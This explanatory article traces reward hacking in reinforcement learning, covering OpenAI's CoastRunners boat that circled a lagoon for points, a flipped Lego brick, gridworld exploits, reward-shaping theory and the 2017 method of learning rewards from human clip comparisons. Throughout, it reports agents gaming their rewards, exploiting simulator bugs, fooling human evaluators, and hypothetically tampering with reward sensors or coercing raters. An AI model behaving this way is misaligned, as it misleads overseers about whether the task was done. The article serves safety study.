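# Game and simulation exploits and OpenAI's case for learning rewards from human judgments

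## Reward functions and why researchers distrusted them by 2016

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Sometimes the program collects the reward without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Between 2016 and 2019 OpenAI, then a young research laboratory in San Francisco, published several cases of it from video games and physics simulators. In the same years its researchers worked on a replacement for hand-written rewards, in which people compare short samples of a program's behavior and a neural network learns from their choices which behavior to reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) justified the change on the grounds that a written goal that is too simple, or slightly wrong, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior.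 How far the published cases support that argument depends on what went wrong in each.

### Agents, rewards and returns

OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, the opening chapter of an online course, divides reinforcement learning into an agent and an environment. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the agent is the program that steers it, and the environment is everything the program senses or acts on, including the flat, the furniture, the dust, and the machine's own wheels and brushes. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a reading from the bumper, and picks an action, such as a left turn. Observations usually leave something out, like the dust behind the sofa.

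The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. One cleaning run, from when the machine leaves its dock until it returns, is an episode.

The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number at each step. Suppose the manufacturer sets it at one point for every gram of dust the machine picks up. The sum of these points is the return, and the purpose of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over all the runs that chance might produce. Designers often discount the sum. They choose a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that lies t steps in the future by γ to the power t:

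R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, ten grams of dust are worth 10 points now and about 3.5 points if the machine reaches them ten steps later. OpenAI justifies this discounting on the grounds that people generally prefer cash now to cash later, and that an infinite sum of rewards may have no finite value unless the later terms shrink.

Because this formula counts only points, it can give a higher return for never finishing a job than for finishing it. At γ = 0.99, a policy that earns one point at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If finishing the job ends the episode and pays a single bonus of 50, collecting points forever is worth at least twice as much. A training algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used in most of its later projects, runs the current policy, checks which actions led to better returns than expected, and makes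 those actions somewhat more likely. If the policy starts collecting the endless points during training, PPO will reinforce that behavior.

### Why designers settle for a proxy

The owner of the vacuum cleaner wants a clean flat, probably also a quiet one, and a calm cat. No sensor measures all that, but a sensor can weigh dust, so the designer uses the weight of the dust as a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the real goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, so designers end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Designers are especially tempted to use a proxy in video games because the games come with a score.

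Outside games, the designer has to write the reward function from scratch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that function would look like, although anyone can recognize a scrambled egg.

A reward function can fail even when the goal sounds easy to write down. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey by DeepMind researchers, describes a 2017 experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the brick over instead of stacking it. A fuller rule would also have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom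 face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, conditions that are obvious once someone has seen the flip.

Another practice is reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps. An agent that starts with random movements may never complete a hard task by luck, in which case a reward for completion alone teaches it nothing. Small intermediate rewards help, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that they can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that each position has a fixed value, and the agent gains the difference when it moves to a better position and loses it when it moves back, so going in a circle adds no net reward.

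Krakovna and colleagues observe that the same small mistake in the reward matters more as algorithms get better. A strong algorithm finds the flipped brick, while a weak one might never discover it and might blunder into something closer to the intended solution.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Researchers had made most of these complaints before, in scattered places. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) collected them and turned them into a research agenda. Three of its six authors worked at OpenAI then or later. John Schulman was already there. Paul Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, and did a small part of his work on the paper at OpenAI. Amodei was at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, but had moved to OpenAI by the end of August. A year later, Christiano and Amodei both signed the human-preferences paper as OpenAI researchers.

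*Concrete Problems* is about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended and that results from poor design. It leaves superintelligent machines aside, on the ground that such scenarios invite speculation, and uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its example instead. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. In Conn (2016), *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Amodei said that he found it natural, as a researcher, to think of the problems this way.

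The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, in which case the system misbehaves even if it learns perfectly from unlimited data. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across the room has no incentive to steer around a vase, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls the broken vase a negative side effect. The paper also classes reward hacking as a problem of choosing the wrong objective.

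Or the designer may know the right objective but find that it takes too long to evaluate often. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of how happy a user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the robot's work in detail. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot must rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt or a pleased expression. In the interview with Conn, Amodei called such a sign a "cheaper proxy" for whether the human is happy.

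Finally, the objective may be correct and practical to evaluate, but the learning process may be at fault. For example, a cleaning robot might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting with mopping techniques, or ruin an office with cleaning agents it learned to use on a factory floor.

Human judgment serves in this scheme mostly as the correct objective, but one that takes too much human time to consult often. Among the ways to reduce that time, Amodei and colleagues list a model that learns to predict the reward, and they cite a 2014 project that had done a version of this with direct human feedback. A neural network that predicts human judgments and whose output serves as the reward is now called a reward model. The idea was thus on the agenda in 2016, chiefly as a way to save human time. They also expected it to help against cheating, though their argument depends entirely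 on the true reward coming from a reliable human evaluation. With such evaluations, even rare ones, a robot gains nothing by hiding a mess under the rug, because a deceived user's happy face no longer predicts the reward.

### Where reward hacking comes from

Amodei and colleagues traced reward hacking to six causes, several of which are problems of measurement. A cleaning robot can confirm that an office is clean only through its sensors, so if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by covering its camera. A measure may also track the goal only until it is optimized. Bleach consumption goes along with clean floors, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law. Measures can also create feedback loops. An advertising system that prints popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still, and after a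 while clicks are a poor measure of which ads are useful.

Agents can also exploit the software and hardware behind a task. Complex software has more bugs than simple software, and an agent with many available strategies has more ways to run into them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites a demonstration that a player can, in principle, execute arbitrary code from inside Super Mario. The reward is also computed by a physical system, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it, which researchers call wireheading. The paper treats setups with a person in the reward loop as the most worrying, since the agent could then gain reward by coercing that person.

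The remaining cause concerns goals so abstract that a neural network has to learn them from examples. Such networks can produce badly wrong outputs for certain unusual inputs. If a learned reward function assigns far too high a reward to some strange behavior, optimization may lead the agent to it. This problem applies fully to reward models, which two of the people who described it in 2016 later built.

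The paper offers ten remedies, all of which it describes as partial, including capping the total reward, combining several rewards, and planting "trip wires" that reveal an agent's attempts to cheat. A cap, for example, does not stop a robot from covering its camera.

Most of the examples in *Concrete Problems* are hypothetical, and the paper acknowledges that the practical damage was limited. It says these problems might not occur in the simple systems of 2016, or that designers could correct them along the way. It also describes some real cases. A genetic algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit had produced a radio that picked up emissions from a nearby computer, and reinforcement learning agents had won video games through glitches.

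They also considered the obvious objection that a bad objective reflects the incompetence of whoever wrote it, and that the cure is to write a better one. They replied that reward hacking occurs in so many unrelated fields that general causes are a more likely explanation. That is plausible, but a collection of failures cannot show how often written rewards fail, because nobody collects the ones that work. The same limitation applies to the list of about 60 examples that Krakovna and colleagues had compiled by 2020. As late as 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found little systematic work on when reward hacking occurs. It studied the question experimentally, using nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for tasks that ranged from traffic control to an Atari game.

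*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, also from 2022, adds mathematical support. It calls a proxy unhackable if a policy change that raises the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, no proxy is unhackable unless one of the two reward functions is constant or both rank all policies alike. So for almost every proxy, some policy change raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. The theorem does not establish whether training will ever produce such a change, and useful unhackable proxies do exist when the choice is limited to a finite set of policies.

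### Three kinds of exploit

OpenAI's cases differ in where the fault lay, and the distinctions that Krakovna and colleagues draw fit them well. The vacuum cleaner example can illustrate each distinction.

A *misspecified reward* is highest for behavior the designer did not want, even though the environment works as built. For example, a vacuum cleaner that earns one point per gram of dust collected can raise its score by dumping its bin onto the carpet and vacuuming up the same dust again.

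An *environment exploit* uses a bug or an unplanned mechanic in a game or simulator to gain reward. For example, a simulated vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust could learn to ram a certain table leg because doing so adds a kilogram to its dust counter.

*Fooling the evaluator* means earning good human ratings without achieving what the rater believes the agent has achieved. For example, if the owner grades the floor from a photograph, a vacuum cleaner can earn a good rating by parking on a stain to hide it.

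These categories overlap. Krakovna and colleagues regard a simulator bug as a sort of misspecification too, since the designer wrongly assumed that the simulated physics was sound. There is also no objective test for whether a surprising solution counts as an exploit. They put the flipped brick on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert players in 2016, and the difference is whether the designers were pleased. The distinctions are still useful because each problem needs a different repair. To deal with the tipped bin, the manufacturer has to change the reward, while the table leg requires a software fix and the stain requires a better photograph. A human judge who watches the machine empty its bin onto the carpet will mark it down, but can do nothing about a stain that the photograph does not show.

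### The cases in order

The boat example was the only exploit of a written reward that OpenAI published early enough to have influenced the human-preferences paper of June 2017. The later exploits illustrate the argument for learning from human judgments but could not have prompted it.

- June 2016: Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- December 21, 2016: OpenAI describes a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circles for points instead of finishing the race.
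- June 12 and 13, 2017: DeepMind (2017) and, a day later, OpenAI present their joint method for learning a reward from human comparisons. OpenAI's post includes a simulated gripper that fooled its evaluators.
- April 5, 2018: OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) opens a competition in which algorithms have to play video game levels they have not seen before.
- May 25, 2018: OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) reports characters in two games that run in endless loops to collect points.
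- July 4, 2018: OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) announces a record score in an Atari game. The notes that accompany the code, *atari reset*, mention that the agent exploits a flaw in the emulator.
- September 17, 2019: OpenAI researchers submit *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the paper on hide-and-seek.
- September 19, 2019: OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports language models that learned to copy sentences because the human labelers preferred copied ones.

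## CoastRunners: the boat that circled for points

On December 5, 2016, OpenAI released software that let a learning agent play computer games the way a person does, by looking at the pixels on a screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The announcement, *Universe* (2016), lists a thousand Flash games (small browser games common at the time). A hundred of them came with a reward function.

Finding those hundred rewards took some engineering. In Atari games, researchers could read a player's success from the game's memory, but Flash games stored it in too many different ways. Many Flash games showed a score on the screen, so OpenAI built a neural network that read the digits and passed them to the agent as its reward. This made the score the easiest reward to use. Rewarding a boat for progress around a course would have meant working out its position from the picture, then repeating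 that work for each new game.

OpenAI also mentioned training agents on several racing games, which it did not name. Sixteen days later, Clark and Amodei described what had happened in one of them.

### The lagoon

CoastRunners is a motorboat race. As Clark and Amodei describe it, most people think the goal is to finish fast, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would still reflect the goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems could race.

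The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. Targets in CoastRunners reappear some time after a boat knocks them over, and the agent learned to turn in a large circle that brought it to each one just as it reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

That figure alone doesn't prove that the score was a bad reward, because the humans may have cared more about winning than about hitting targets. Stronger evidence is that circling earned more points than a boat can earn by completing the course in the normal way, so better training would have given the agent no reason to race. The game worked as built, which makes this a misspecified reward rather than an environment exploit.

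On OpenAI's benchmark, the agent would have ranked above human drivers. Whether its use of a loophole is a failure depends on the benchmark's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues argue that if researchers only want to compare learning algorithms, using a loophole does not matter, and finding one is even a good sign. They blame such behavior on how the task is specified, not on the algorithm. Clark and Amodei also blamed the algorithm, introducing the boat as a case of reinforcement learning algorithms breaking. They wanted both goals that agents cannot misinterpret and algorithms that do not try to subvert their environment.

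OpenAI published no paper on the experiment, so everything known about it comes from this one blog post and its video clip. Clark and Amodei do not name the learning algorithm or give the length of training, the raw scores, the number of runs or the number of human players. So nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether every agent ended up in the lagoon or only the one in the clip. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the post as its only report on the case. Its entry also lists the problem as occurring after deployment, although the experiment took place only in a video game.

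Retellings have added to the story. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes the agent as "losing every race". Clark and Amodei report no race results, though a boat that stays in a lagoon would plausibly lose.

### Why circling can pay more

An invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose an episode lasts 120 seconds, every target is worth one point, and the three targets in the lagoon return every 12 seconds. The circling boat gets through ten rounds:

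3 × (120 / 12) = 30 points

The course has 20 targets that a boat can hit only once, and crossing the finish line adds a bonus of b points and ends the episode. A boat that hits every target and finishes earns 20 + b points, while circling earns 30, so finishing scores higher only if b exceeds 10. Without a bonus, circling earns 50% more than a perfect race. Clark and Amodei mention no bonus for finishing in CoastRunners.

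Small changes to the invented numbers move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Circling earns | Finishing earns | Finishing wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 + b | b exceeds 10 |
| Lagoon targets return every 20 seconds | 18 | 20 + b | always |
| Episode lasts 240 seconds | 60 | 20 + b | b exceeds 40 |
| Discounting at γ = 0.99 per second | about 16.4 | about 11.3 + 0.3b | b exceeds about 17 |

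The discounted row assumes a racing boat needs the full two minutes and hits its 20 targets at even intervals. Discounting hurts the racing boat because the bonus comes at the end, when a point is worth only 0.3 times as much as at the start.

If the targets had reappeared more slowly, the same scoring rule would have produced a boat that races, and the researchers' assumption about the score would have looked correct. A game designer has little reason to check this timing, since human players want to win anyway. The fires and collisions also don't count toward the score. If a score counts only targets, a crash lowers it only through the time the boat loses.

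### Extra rewards that do not pay for circles

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) developed the theory of potential-based shaping and showed which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Other extra rewards can easily change it. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a soccer agent earns a small extra reward for touching the ball. The agent may learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win.

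Ng and colleagues' solution gives every state s of the game a fixed number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over an episode that runs from state s₀ to state s_T in T steps, with each extra reward discounted in the usual way, nearly everything cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

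Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends only on where the agent started, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

Without discounting, the extra rewards around a closed loop add up to zero, but with discounting a single loop can leave a small remainder. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore claims only that no policy can raise its total return by looping, though individual steps around a loop may earn high rewards.

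In the invented race, the potential rises from 0 at the start to 20 at the finish line and is about 8 at the lagoon. Without discounting, a boat that enters the lagoon has collected 8 points, and it then loses in one half of each circle what it gains in the other. After two minutes it still has 8 points, whereas the reappearing targets would have given it 30. A boat that finishes has 20 + b. Under the strict rule, the potential is also subtracted from both boats' scores at the end, so the boat that finishes keeps b and the circling boat has 0.

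In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind applied this theory to CoastRunners, which they present as a case of poorly designed shaping. They say the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and that this reward changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

They are right about the mathematics. After one circle, the boat is back where it was and the targets have reappeared, but the score is three points higher. Without discounting, no potential can produce that gain. The theorem alone does not show that the best policy had to change. Ng and colleagues proved only that, without further assumptions about the environment, rewards of any other form may change it. In the invented race, the same targets are harmless when the finishing bonus is large enough. For CoastRunners, the evidence that the score favored the lagoon is Clark and Amodei's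 comparison with a normal finish.

The word "shaping" fits less well. A shaping reward is added to a reward for the task, and the theorem guarantees that the best policy for the task reward stays the best. Clark and Amodei describe no task reward for finishing, only the game's score, which they used unchanged. If they had replaced the targets with a potential and added nothing else, finishing, circling and sitting still would all have earned the same, so somebody would still have had to write a reward for finishing. DeepMind's reading works if the designers' unwritten wish to see the boat finish counts as the task reward, but then the larger mistake was leaving that wish out of the reward they gave the agent.

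### The boat race on a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the case into an experiment that anyone can repeat. The researchers built a set of tiny worlds at DeepMind, each with a reward the agent can see and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. Three of the researchers, Leike, Martic and Shane Legg, had co-written the human-preferences paper five months earlier.

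Their boat race takes place on a ring of eight squares around a wall. Four squares carry arrows that point clockwise. The boat gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the arrow's direction, and it loses 1 point every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The hidden score is the boat's clockwise motion minus its counterclockwise motion.

A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. The boat can also step back off an arrow square and onto it again, which takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Cheating on the grid therefore earns the same half a point per step as racing, whereas circling in CoastRunners earned more than racing.

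Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, using 20 random seeds and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms still learned to move back and forth in place instead of completing laps. This is probably because an agent making random moves will find a two-step pattern much sooner than an eight-step lap. If so, an agent can learn to exploit a loophole that earns only as much reward as the intended behavior, because the loophole is easier to find.

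Leike and colleagues attribute the problem to a reward that is "not potential shaped". Stepping back and forth does break the rule for potential shaping, because the boat gains a point and ends up where it started. But a potential alone would not fix this race. A lap also ends where it began, so a potential that depends only on the boat's square gives no reward for a lap either. The designer has to reward laps separately or keep count of them.

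Rewarding net progress around the track works. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) used this reward to train ten well-behaved boats with PPO for an experiment on the same grid, because, it reports, an agent trained on the visible reward alone finds the exploit by itself. Net progress is also a written reward. On a ring of eight squares, people can write a sound reward once they have seen the exploit, and nobody has to judge the boat's driving. In Universe the obstacle was practical, because OpenAI wanted rewards for many games and had ready access only to their scores.

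### Demonstrations, feedback and similar games

Besides more care in designing reward functions, Clark and Amodei proposed three lines of research that OpenAI was pursuing. An agent could learn from demonstrations, copying how people play instead of maximizing a score. Since nearly all people try to complete the course, the agent would too. People could also give feedback, by rating whole episodes or by sharing the controls with the agent. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. Finishing is the goal of most racing games, so the agent would prioritize it even in a game whose scoring favors something else.

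OpenAI was already using demonstrations in Universe. It recorded people playing, trained agents to imitate them, and then switched to reinforcement learning on the given reward. In CoastRunners, that last step could have led the boat back to the lagoon, because circling would still have scored higher. An agent that only imitates avoids this, but it has no signal for driving better than the people it imitates.

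Everitt and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect human input to help. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If the reward there is far too high, nothing the agent sees elsewhere contradicts it. They also proved that no policy is safe when observed rewards can differ from the true ones in any way. Every policy's worst-case loss of true reward, compared with the best policy, is at least half that of the worst policy. A human demonstration gives the agent information about a state from outside that state. When a human driver passes the entrance to the lagoon and heads for the finish line, the agent can infer that the course ahead is worth more than the lagoon, whatever the score in the lagoon. Occasional careful human evaluations can serve the same purpose.

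Clark and Amodei's own doubts were mostly about transfer from other games. An agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much, and then do it where the stakes are higher. They also worried that a neural network that computes rewards may assign high ones to some strange situations, a concern *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already raised.

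### Would a little feedback have been enough?

Clark and Amodei thought it possible that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented" the circling. This is plausible, since a person watching a burning boat go round in a lagoon needs no expertise to give it a bad mark. But they do not report trying it, and there seems to have been no later test on CoastRunners itself.

Leike and colleagues did not test learned rewards on their grid either, although they expected them to help. They wrote that the problem would disappear if an agent could learn a reward that matches the hidden score, but that a slightly wrong learned reward could still be gamed where feedback is scarce. They also set a stricter standard than Clark and Amodei's remark implies. A solution to their gridworlds may use human feedback, but not on the agent's behavior in the gridworld used for the test. By that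 standard, penalizing the boat for circling in one lagoon would be a general solution only if it also kept the agent out of traps that no one had rated.

The closest later experiment with the boat race used language models. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash planned the boat's moves, and a program that knew the hidden score warned them after each bad step. Even without warnings, both models drove clockwise, the right direction, from the start. The warnings mattered only once the models began rewriting their own instructions after each round. Claude then stayed on course with warnings, but in its median run without them it ended up going the wrong way.

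This is weak support for Clark and Amodei. The wrong-way runs also earned less visible reward than clean laps (−5 against 10), so the reward did not draw the boat off course as the targets in the lagoon had. No human gave any feedback, and the results rest on three random seeds. The boat race was also sensitive to mistaken warnings. When the program gave false alarms on 5 percent of the harmless steps, Claude's final hidden score was negative, though it recovered at higher false-alarm rates.

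*Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) used comparisons of short clips, which is closer to the method OpenAI would adopt. It was tested in another gridworld from the same suite, in which an agent waters plants and can step into a bucket that makes the whole garden look watered. A program replaced the human judge and never preferred a clip in which the agent used the bucket. The agent learned to water nearly as well as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent whose garden had no bucket. Training took a fair amount of feedback, 1,000 comparisons at each of four clip lengths, all from a program designed to make no errors.

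Frye and Feige trained the policy directly on the judgments because they saw a difficulty in learning a reward from them. When people compare clips of equal length, their choices can't be used to determine whether every reward should be a little higher or lower, which can affect whether a boat finishes. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per second for racing and 0 for circling, and a race takes 60 seconds while a circling boat stays out for 120. Racing earns 60 points and circling earns none. Adding 2 points to every second leaves each comparison of equal-length clips unchanged, but racing now earns 180 and circling earns 240, because the circling boat collects the extra points for longer. Frye and Feige note that designers can correct for this by adjusting the average reward, but they would have to do so by experiment for each new task.

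## The backflip: a reward learned from 900 human comparisons

Frye and Feige were trying to improve on the method that OpenAI and DeepMind presented together in June 2017. Christiano and colleagues hoped to use that method to train agents for tasks in which people can recognize good behavior but can't necessarily demonstrate it. For instance, it is hard to demonstrate a somersault to a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body. They also wanted people without technical training to be able to teach an agent without spending much time on it.

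Time was the harder requirement to meet. The agents of 2017 needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to rate, so Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of the behavior and used a reward model to score the rest.

### The training loop

The policy and the reward model are separate neural networks, and both start with random weights. The policy moves the robot or plays the game. At each step the reward model takes the observation and the action and outputs a number, which the learning algorithm uses as the reward. The agent never receives the environment's own reward.

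Software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the policy's behavior and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". Each usable answer goes into a database, and a training program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far. The policy trains on the updated rewards. These processes run at the same time, so training continues while the person compares clips.

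With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, while with longer ones the time per answer grew roughly in line with the length. Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest length at which this growth held, and settled on 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots. Using single frames on the robot tasks gave much worse results for the same number of answers.

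The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. Comparisons also worked better for training the reward model. In one test on the robot tasks, the researchers trained it on the true total reward of each clip instead, and it did much worse, even though a total contains more information than a comparison. They suspect that the rewards varied too widely in scale for the model to predict them well.

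Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the simulated robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari games. Both belong to the same family as PPO, and such algorithms work fairly well with a reward that changes during training. TRPO limits how far one update can move the policy, which can leave an agent exploring too little when the reward keeps shifting, so the researchers added a small bonus for randomness in its actions. PPO appeared only in a later open-source version of the method. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* lists it as one of three algorithms included with the code.

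### From choices to a reward

People supply choices, but the policy needs numbers. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues assume that a person's choice depends on a hidden reward, which adds up over the length of a clip. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the reward model's outputs over two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

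This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise choices into scores. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Only the difference matters here too, so reward sums of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as sums of 12 and 11.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible. It does so by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons in the database:

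loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂]

P₂ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the second clip, or 1 − P₁. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose the second, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are one half. The researchers leave out the pairs that nobody could compare.

Suppose the reward model's outputs add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The formula gives

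P₁ = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718) = 0.731

Christiano and colleagues make one correction before they compute the loss. They assume that 10 percent of the time a person answers at random, and a random answer picks the first clip half the time:

P₁ = 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708

If the person chose the first clip, this pair adds −ln 0.708, or 0.345, to the loss. A tie would add 0.788, and a choice of the second clip would add 1.231. In that last case, training would reduce the loss by lowering the predicted rewards along the first clip and raising them along the second. The person never indicates which moment determined the choice, so the reward model can learn this only from many answers, as certain movements recur in the clips that people prefer.

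The correction matters most when the model is confident. If the two sums are 10 and 0 and the person presses the wrong key, the mistake adds 10 to the loss without the correction, as much as 29 answers like the one in the example, and training would change the reward model a lot to fit it. With the correction, the mistake adds only about 3. People make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, and the plain formula does not allow for this.

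Frye and Feige's objection that such comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards matters little in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards so that they average zero. They also removed every episode that ends early, for example when a robot falls over, because such endings give the agent hints about its task. When all episodes are the same length, changing the level of the rewards changes every policy's return by the same amount.

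### Choosing the next pair

To avoid using a person's few hundred answers on pairs whose outcome the reward model can already predict, Christiano and colleagues train three reward models at once. Each learns from its own random sample of the answers, so the three differ somewhat. The policy trains on the average of their normalized outputs.

To choose new questions, the software draws ten times as many pairs of clips as the person will see and keeps the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most. The person will probably see a pair if the models put the left clip's chance of winning at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but probably not if they put it at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7.

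Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it gave worse results than random selection. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that the models' predictions also differ on clips that are confusing, and human answers about those clips add little useful training information.

The timing of the comparisons also matters. For the robot tasks, a quarter of them come from a policy that still moves at random. The rate of new comparisons then falls to half its initial level after two million steps and a quarter after six million. The comparisons continue because the policy, as it improves, gets into situations that no earlier clip contained, and the reward model's outputs there are guesses until a person has judged some of them.

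### TAMER, APRIL and other predecessors

Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work on the same basic idea. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person trained a Tetris player by sending it reward signals as it played. By its third game, the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it reached that level about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer.

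The same researchers described the approach more generally in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009). A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example with a button. A model learns to predict this signal for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The agent doesn't add up future approval, because an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences of each action. A Tetris trainer, for example, can disapprove of a badly placed piece immediately, long before it leads to a loss. Knox and Stone already noted benefits such as letting lay people train the agent and not having to code an evaluation function.

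But the trainer has to keep up with the agent. Knox and Stone found that when an agent takes several steps per second, a person can't respond to each one, so they needed a way to divide a signal among recent actions. The clips avoid this problem because people judge recordings at their own pace. Judging clips also takes less foresight. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happens in the clip, and relied on reinforcement learning to find which earlier actions lead to good clips.

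*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) is closer still. It starts from swarm robotics, where an expert knows what the swarm should do but can neither write a reward for an individual robot nor demonstrate its part. The expert can still rank the robots' behavior. In the paper's algorithm, the agent demonstrates a policy, the expert compares it with the best one so far, and the algorithm updates its model of the expert's preferences and picks the next policy to show. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn competent policies in two simulated tasks, one involving a car on a mountain and the other cancer treatment.

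Their simple model of the expert grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each run by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster, and gave every cluster a weight. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks instead, and had people compare short clips rather than whole runs. They estimate that judging whole runs would take about ten times as much human time per answer. Their experiments needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier experiments, but less than ten times as much human time.

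"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" credits its way of questioning people to a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, which also compared short stretches of behavior but tested the idea only with simulated answers. The later paper claims scale as its own contribution, saying that nobody had used human feedback to train deep reinforcement learning agents on behavior this complex. The backflip was a good way to demonstrate that.

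### Teaching Hopper to flip

The robot is called Hopper. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation for a current version of the simulation, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot, joined by three motorized hinges. Its usual task is to hop forward. The standard reward is higher for staying upright and moving forward faster, and slightly lower for using large motor forces. By default, an episode ends when the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, which would cut off any backflip near its start. Christiano and colleagues had removed such endings, so they could teach the robot to do a backflip.

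The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, so the average answer took under four seconds. Meanwhile, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulator running much faster than real time. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, so the 900 pairs contained at most 45 minutes of footage, or about 1 percent of those 70 hours. By the end, Hopper could flip backward, land upright and do it again.

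### The reward they wrote by hand

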